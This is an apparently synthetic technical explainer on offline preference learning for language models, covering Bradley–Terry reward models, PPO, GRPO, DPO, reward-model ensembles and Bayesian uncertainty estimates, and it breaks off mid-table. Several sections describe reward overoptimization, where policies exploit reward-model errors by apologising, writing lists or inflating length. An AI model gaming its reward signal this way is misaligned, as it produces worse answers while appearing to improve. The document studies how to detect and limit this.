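# Offline preference learning with uncertainty-aware reward models for language model alignment

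## Learning a reward from fixed comparisons and training against it

Preference learning fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these comparisons, fit a reward model that scores any response to a prompt, and then train the language model to give responses that score well. Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of comparisons, with no new human labels added during training. Even a large set covers only a small fraction of what a language model can write, so many of the scores are guesses, and training tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. An uncertainty-aware reward model also estimates how well the data support each score, so that training can give less weight to high scores that rest on little evidence.

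### From comparisons to scores

Developers start with a pretrained language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. In the standard pipeline, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, this model writes two responses to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Each record in the resulting preference dataset holds a prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Developers often reuse a public dataset instead of collecting their own, and its responses may come from a different model.

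Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a labeller prefers the first is 0.69. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

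The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

For the pair above, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller preferred the response with reward 1.2, and 1.17 if they preferred the other. A label the reward model gave a low probability produces a larger loss and changes the scores more.

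This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so the data don't determine their absolute level. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt turns 1.2 and 0.4 into 11.2 and 10.4, but the probability is still 0.69 and the loss is unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that any reward function r(x, y) is equivalent to r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not mean that the first response is better. This is harmless for a single reward model, but it makes scores from several reward models harder to compare, since each model may have learned different constants. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero.

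### The objective and its solution

Next comes the training of the policy, the language model under fine-tuning. Its objective has two parts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that the policy started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two models agree. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

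This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The arbitrary constant C(x) scales every product and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels here too.

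Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Learned reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.56 |

Training raises the probability of response C from 10% to about 56%, which is what the developer wants if C is the best answer. But if the reward of 3 is an error and C deserves a 0, the average learned reward rises from 0.70 to 1.98 while the average true reward falls from 0.40 to 0.30, and nothing in the training run would reveal the fall. Errors in the other direction do much less damage. A mistaken reward of −3 would have left C below 1%, compared with 6% under the correct reward of 0.

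A larger β helps. With β at 3, C rises only to 20%, and the average true reward is 0.42, slightly better than at the start. But if C's estimated reward of 3 had been correct, the same β would have lost most of the gain. The KL penalty is a weak defence because it penalizes distance from the reference model whatever the reason for the move. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that one would like the policy to move away where the improvement is certain.

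### Best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO

For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x) because it is a sum over every possible text, so existing methods approximate the solution in different ways.

Best-of-n uses the reward model to select responses without training the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires n generations. A larger n optimizes more strongly against the reward model. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 4.5 nats for n = 256.

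Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself, alternating between sampling from it and making several passes of updates on the samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In RLHF, a second network, the value model, predicts the reward, and the update raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to more reward than predicted. A clipping rule keeps the steps small. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a limit such as 1.2 or 0.8 in the direction that raises the objective, moving further does not raise it any more. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but this pessimism concerns the size of a step, not uncertainty about the reward. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token.

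Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes sampling a group of responses to each prompt from the policy, and uses groups of 64. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 4 become advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If the reward of 4 is a mistake, that response is still the only one the update makes more likely. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the loss rather than in the rewards.

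Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward second term depends on the prompt alone, so it is one of those constants that the Bradley–Terry model ignores. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss yields a loss for the policy:

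−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

Minimising the DPO loss on the preference dataset raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the policy also serves as its own reward model. In the 2023 experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as PPO or better at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

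### Two meanings of "offline"

All four methods can be offline in the sense that the human labels can stay fixed throughout, but they differ in where the responses come from. With PPO, GRPO and best-of-n, the policy keeps generating new responses, so the reward model has to score text that no labeller has seen. With standard DPO, the policy learns only from the response pairs in the dataset, and its behaviour on everything else depends on how the network generalises.

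Both arrangements depend on coverage, meaning how well the fixed data represent the responses the policy would give, but they fail in different ways. A policy that generates responses during training can produce ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A policy that trains on fixed pairs never receives such scores, but it also gets no correction for text outside the pairs.

Papers use the word "online" in different ways, which often causes confusion. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to mean learning from samples of the policy being trained, and cites work suggesting that this often beats learning from fixed samples. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, run "online DPO", in which the current policy generates new pairs of responses and a judge model labels them. Although the responses are collected online, the human labels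 are offline, because the judge learned from a fixed dataset and no person labels anything during the run.

### Overoptimization

Training against a learned reward can lead to overoptimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, its rewards inflated, and the run collapsed.

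In their classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because checking a policy against human judgement at every stage of training would take far too many labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track both the learned reward and the "true" reward during optimisation.

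The learned reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed for a while, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold reward followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for PPO

where a captures the early gain and b the damage that builds up with distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose that formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller b. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance whatever their size. Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the run stop earlier on the same curve, and did not buy more gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their training settings.

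Ordinary noise in the learned reward cannot explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Picking responses with a high learned reward then selects equally for quality and noise, so each extra point of learned reward still brings half a point of true reward. A decline requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and a policy trained against it ends up writing answers far longer than anyone wants.

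As a remedy, they also considered collecting new human comparisons on the policy's latest responses, retraining the reward model and continuing to train the policy. If a and b stay the same in every round, spreading the distance d over k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. Offline learning can't use this remedy because its comparisons are fixed.

These models were small by present standards, and the gold model's labels had no noise. The basic finding has since held up, with some changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO-type methods, so removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with β at 0.005 and measured quality with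 two gold models of 8 billion parameters. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in learned reward had no counterpart in gold reward. But the gold reward plateaued instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. When they loosened the penalty to β = 0.001 in an exploratory run, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, against at most 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05. So a developer who uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point may only waste training effort, whereas Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without the penalty, saw the gold reward fall.

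How far a policy can safely be trained against a learned reward depends on the amount of data, but the 2022 experiments did not establish exactly how. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the relation from a simple selection problem, in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so the best possible outcome is to find the best of 2M draws, which on average is at most s·√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The full result also allows for the fact that only some responses suit a given prompt. A KL budget of K nats separately caps the gain at s·√(2K). The lower cap is the one that applies, so K should grow in step with log M and no faster. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

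They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, selecting among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With noise-free labels, the square-root-of-log formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The experiments select or reweight responses from the reference model and do not train a policy.

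A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that it will guide training well. Raychev and colleagues trained judge models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for creative writing and used them in online DPO. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive, so the study doesn't settle whether judges should reason first. It does show that a judge can be more accurate on the old pairs and still give worse guidance on new ones.

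### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's prediction for a comparison can be uncertain because people disagree about which response is better. If 60 of 100 labellers prefer a brisk answer to a chatty one, more labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not remove the disagreement. This variation in the labels themselves is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this disagreement, since a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41.

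Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data. For example, if a reward model trained only on short answers to everyday questions scores a ten-page legal brief, the dataset hardly constrains that score, and a second reward model trained on the same data might give a quite different one. Adding comparisons between legal briefs would narrow the range of scores. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters most for overoptimization, because a policy that moves away from the reference model also moves towards responses that the dataset barely covers.

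The standard reward model does not separate disagreement among labellers from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that labellers split evenly on many similar pairs, or that the training data contained nothing similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, also criticises the usual pipeline for relying on a single number for each response and neglecting epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is important when training a policy. If labellers split evenly, the two responses are about equally good and it hardly matters which one the policy gives, but if the model lacks similar data, either response could be terrible.

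## Ensembles of reward models

Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several reward models for the same task. Each model scores every response, and the spread of a response's scores serves as the estimate. The models should agree where the training data determine the score and differ where they have to extrapolate.

### Mean and standard deviation

Members trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so developers must vary the training. Usually they change the random seed, which sets the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Some also use bootstrapping, which gives each member a different sample of the comparisons. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained each member on a random half of the comparisons and counted each comparison in that half twice.

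If N members give a response the rewards r₁ to r_N, the ensemble's reward and uncertainty are their mean and standard deviation:

r̄ = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ and u = √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (N − 1) )

Suppose five members of an ensemble give response A rewards of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and give response B rewards of 0.6, 1.1, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.6. B has the higher mean, 2.4 against 2.0, but its standard deviation is 1.61 against 0.16. Training on the mean alone would push the policy towards B, but subtracting even half a standard deviation from each mean puts A ahead. With only five members, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, typically off by about a third if the scores are normally distributed.

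### Why the scores need centring

Each member's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, which can make members seem to disagree when they agree. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 3. Both predict that 73% of labellers will prefer the first response, but the standard deviation for each response is 2.1, which wrongly suggests high uncertainty. Taking the lowest score also fails, because it always comes from the member with the lowest constant and ignores the other member. Only the mean avoids the problem, because averaging the constants shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount.

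With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add to remove these constants, each member's loss for a pair is:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

They set η to 0.01. In the example, both members would end up with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would vanish. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. It belongs there with a minus sign, or with a plus sign in a loss, as here.)

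The penalty applies only to training pairs, so scores on a new prompt are centred only as far as the members have generalised. Using the difference between two responses' scores avoids this problem because the constants cancel. Gleave and Irving used such differences when they measured how much the members' predicted preference probabilities varied. But reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single response, so centring matters there.

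### A negative result in 2022

Gleave and Irving were among the first to test whether ensembles of fine-tuned language models give useful uncertainty estimates. They copied a pretrained model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned the whole network on people's comparisons of summaries. They did this for models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

One test was active learning, where an algorithm picks the comparisons people label next. If the spread between ensemble members shows where the reward model lacks data, labelling the comparisons with the largest spread should improve it fastest. A 417-million-parameter model chose 4,096 comparisons, each time taking the most promising of 16 random candidates. It was no more accurate than a model trained on comparisons chosen at random.

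This could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they also measured the uncertainty directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities, which let them compare each ensemble's spread with its actual error on every pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that the spread ordered the pairs perfectly by error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

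The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. So a reward model's probabilities can be accurate overall and still reveal little about which predictions are wrong for lack of data.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it changes the model so little, which leaves the members little room to differ. Gleave and Irving studied only summarisation and did not test this explanation by varying the pretraining.

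### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the random seed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which also determined the text they saw, since pretraining stopped before covering the whole corpus once. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

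For two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, writing news summaries consistent with the article, they learned from labels on individual examples. Such labels leave no free constant in the reward, so these models needed no centring.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one to another. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on dialogue, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point.

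The reward models diverged when they had to select responses. Given 16 candidate responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose the same one 39–45% of the time, depending on task and size. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed 55–70% of the time, and random choice would give 6% agreement. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs narrowed as the models grew, but at 3 billion parameters it was still 17 percentage points on summaries and 11 on dialogue.

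This also affects how developers should check for overoptimization. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 when measured with models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 with models from other runs. A check with a model from the same run would therefore have revealed only about half of the gap between 2.21 and 1.68.

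The researchers built ensembles of five reward models in two ways. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run, while those of a pretraining ensemble each come from a different run. Each ensemble used its members' average score to select the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

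| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble helped at every model size, and pretraining ensembles helped more. Model size also mattered. On summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter model did as well as five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, which together have more parameters. On dialogue, the five smaller models did slightly better.

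The differences were larger with PPO, which moves the policy much further than best-of-n does. On dialogue with the smallest reward models, the researchers halved the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the policy move even further. The reward assigned by the larger T5 model fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. Overoptimization therefore occurred even with the most diverse ensemble, but the reward fell far less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and β at 0.01, the fine-tuning and pretraining ensembles reached 2.56 and 2.65, against 2.25 for a single model. At that size, most of the benefit came from using any ensemble, and different pretraining added little.

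The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, another Google language model that was not trained on this data, to judge the outputs of the 3-billion-parameter setups. Ensembles again did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 scores did. This suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can make a policy look better than it is.

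For news summaries, ensembles brought only small gains, and it made little difference how their members had been pretrained. The researchers think this is because every reward model rewarded very short summaries, a flaw that was easy to exploit.

### Errors that all members share

The researchers identified that exploit and four others by comparing outputs before and after PPO, using pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter models. In each case, the ensemble shifted the policy in the same direction as its individual members did.

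- In dialogue, about half of the replies became lists after training with the ensemble. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and these were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Labellers had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer that could be wrong.

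An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share, however many members it has. Each member's error has a shared part and an individual part. If the individual parts are independent, averaging five members divides their variance by five, and the standard deviation across members estimates how large they are. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared part, and the standard deviation doesn't measure it. If all five members add two points for an unnecessary list, the mean is two points too high and the standard deviation doesn't change.

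Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy under training can move into regions where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for how far a response is from the preference data.

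High disagreement among ensemble members is a good reason to distrust a score, but low disagreement does not show that the score is right, because the members may have learned the same mistake.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and use a reward model by the number of members. Fu and Xue (2026) timed this in *UMM-RM* with four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. Training took about four hours instead of one, and scoring a batch of responses took four times as long. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute still. Most later work therefore tries to share parts of the network between members or merge the members into one.

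| Method | What has to be stored | Passes through the network per score | Uncertainty estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | N complete models | N | Yes |
| Several output heads | One network, N heads | 1 | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | One network, N heads and N small adapters | N | Yes |
| Dropout during scoring | One model | One for each random sample | Yes |
| Averaged weights | One model | 1 | No |
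| Merged experts | One model | 1 | No |

The true ensemble that needs the least compute gives one network several output layers, or heads, each of which produces its own reward. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues trained three linear heads on a network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of their rewards in PPO. The policy reached about the same gold reward as with three separate reward models. Training the heads took one pass over the data, compared with three passes for each member of the full ensemble.

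This design has a weakness because all the heads work from the same internal representation of a response. If that representation does not capture that an answer is evasive, no head can correct for it. *RewardUQ* describes a version in which the heads are small neural networks. The training loss includes the centring penalty and a second penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. The second penalty helps to keep the heads different where the data do not constrain them to agree.

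**LoRA adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member change the shared network slightly. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wz + BAz instead of Wz. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8, each member has about 66,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs using Meta's Llama 7B and three members per ensemble. With best-of-n, separate models and LoRA adapters gave the best results. With PPO, several full reward models did not fit in memory, and the LoRA ensemble did better than the multi-head ensemble. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test scored out of 10, the LoRA policy averaged 4.35 and the multi-head policy 4.20, a gap not much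 larger than the error margin of about 0.1 on each score.

LoRA alone was not enough to turn a general language model into a good reward model, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole network on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another. The ensemble members therefore shared even more training than those of an ordinary fine-tuning ensemble.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that LoRA members were too alike to give good uncertainty estimates, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. They stack the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix has the same rank as a single A, and if their rows are all independent, it has N times that rank. Rank is hard to optimise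 directly, so training instead raises the ratio of two matrix norms:

‖A‖\* / ‖A‖_F

The ratio is the stacked matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) divided by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). With five members of rank 1, the ratio is 1 if they are identical and √5, or about 2.24, if they are equally large and at right angles to each other.

On human comparisons of dialogue, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model to 71.0% for an ensemble of five LoRA members and 72.0% with the diversity term. On summaries, with a model of about 330 million parameters, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly lower calibration errors for the ensembles, but all the reported errors are close to 0.5. A model with 72% accuracy that always assigned 50% confidence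 would have a calibration error of only 0.22, so these figures are weak evidence about calibration.

The way uncertainty changed during training is better evidence. With ordinary LoRA members, it rose quickly while the policy was still improving, which made good responses hard to distinguish from overoptimized ones. Adding the diversity term made it rise gradually as the policy moved away from the reference model. Training on the diverse ensemble's average score still led to clear overoptimization, and the researchers had to penalise uncertainty as well to prevent it.

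The method trained 1.25% of Llama 2's parameters, although calculating the matrix norm adds to the training time. It makes the ensemble members' weights differ, but members with different weights can still make the same mistakes.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off random units in a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, they leave it on and score the same response several times. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. This method requires only one trained model. *RewardUQ* lists two 2025 studies that used it for reward models. But all the random versions share the same weights and training, and Eisenstein and colleagues warn that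 dropout may miss shared errors for the same reason that ensembles do.

### Merging the members into one model

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) trains several reward models and averages their weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. Averaging works here because the members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close together. Averaging networks without a shared starting point would normally produce a useless model. To make the members differ, the researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the members from different stages of the earlier fine-tuning.

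Weight averaging cannot combine reward models from different pretraining runs, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that their most useful ensembles were made of such models.

Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on Reddit summaries, with labels from a large language model instead of people. A policy trained against the averaged weights of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same language model that supplied the training labels. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further but did not raise the peak quality. Averaging weights gave better results than averaging scores, but the researchers only had the resources to test score averaging with two members.

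Weight averaging seems to be particularly robust to wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than an ensemble of the same members, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the members' scores scales that feature's contribution by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². Under weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its contribution, while one that 20% of runs learn, perhaps by memorising a few bad labels, keeps only 4%.

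The same formula shows that the method cannot remove a bias shared by every run. If every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and the bias remains at full strength. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the merged model provides no disagreement to measure. A developer who wants an uncertainty estimate has to keep the members and score every response with each of them, which requires the memory and compute of a full ensemble.

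Fu and Xue's UMM-RM, which first appeared in December 2025, merges parts of a network instead of whole models. It starts from a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers have several versions, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. UMM-RM makes eight copies of each such layer. One copy is always active, with a weight of 0.75, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to share the remaining 0.25. After training on preferences, UMM-RM takes a weighted average of the eight copies to form one ordinary layer. The always-active copy keeps its 0.75 weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the weights of the rest.

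Training took about two hours, half as long as the ensemble of four took, and scoring was as fast as with a single model. On dialogue comparisons about helpfulness, the best version was 57.6% accurate, against 55.0% for the average of four models. The ordinary reward model was 44.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing, so both improved on a weak baseline. In PPO, the versions that had used four or six routed experts generally kept a higher gold reward than the ensembles and WARM, although the gold reward still declined after its peak. When the always-active copy had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.75, the learned reward kept rising late in training while the gold reward fell.

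The gold model in these experiments was trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test, which had made policies look too good in the T5 experiments. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 nano as a separate judge. The policy from UMM-RM with six routed experts won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy from the four-model average, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. With four routed experts, UMM-RM won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

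## Bayesian uncertainty from a single reward model

Merging an ensemble into one model saves compute but loses the uncertainty estimate. Bayesian methods get an estimate from one trained reward model by working out how far its weights could move before they fit the comparisons noticeably worse. The more a response's reward changes within that range, the less the data determine its score and the higher its estimated uncertainty.

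### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

The simplest version freezes the language model and treats only the last layer's weights θ as uncertain. The frozen network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called features, and the last layer, a linear head, computes the reward as their weighted sum, r = θᵀz.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data arrive. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance 1/κ for each weight. A larger κ, the prior precision, expresses a stronger expectation that the weights are small. Combining the prior with the Bradley–Terry model gives the posterior, the distribution over weights in light of the comparisons. Up to a constant, its negative logarithm is

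L(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀΔᵢ) + (κ/2)·‖θ‖², where Δᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻

The sum is the ordinary reward-model loss, and Δᵢ is the difference in features between the preferred and rejected responses. The best-fit weights θ̂ minimise L, so ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds them.

The posterior itself has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. At θ̂ the slope of L is zero, so close to θ̂ the function looks like a bowl:

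L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log posterior at θ̂, and it measures how sharply that function curves in each direction. Approximating the function as quadratic makes the posterior a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The flatter the function is in a given direction, the less the data constrain the weights along it.

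To find H, take the loss for one comparison, −log σ(m), where m = θᵀΔ. Its second derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p), where p = σ(m) is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The chain rule then brings in Δ twice. Summing over the comparisons and adding the prior gives

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + κI

Since the reward is a weighted sum of θ, it also has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is θ̂ᵀz, and its standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate:

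u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

(In *RewardUQ*, the formula for the best-fit weights uses the average loss, while the Hessian uses the sum. The two match only if the fitting step also divides the prior term by the number of comparisons.)

The factor p(1 − p) weights each comparison by how informative it is. It is 0.25 when the model predicts a 50% chance and about 0.01 when it predicts 99%, because an almost certain outcome reveals little about the exact size of the reward difference.

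Some implementations, including *RewardUQ*, drop this factor to save computation. In active learning, each new batch of labels changes θ̂ and therefore every p, so keeping the factor means recomputing the whole sum. Without it, a new comparison adds one more ΔΔᵀ to a running total. Since the factor never exceeds 0.25, leaving it out makes u at most half of what it should be wherever the data outweigh the prior. Multiplying u by a tuned constant can correct the overall scale, but informative and uninformative comparisons still count equally.

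Suppose a reward model has two features and the prior precision is 1. In 100 comparisons the responses differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in 4 comparisons they differ by one unit in the second only. Without the factor, H is diagonal, with entries 100 + 1 = 101 and 4 + 1 = 5.

| Response features | Calculation | Uncertainty | With every factor at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
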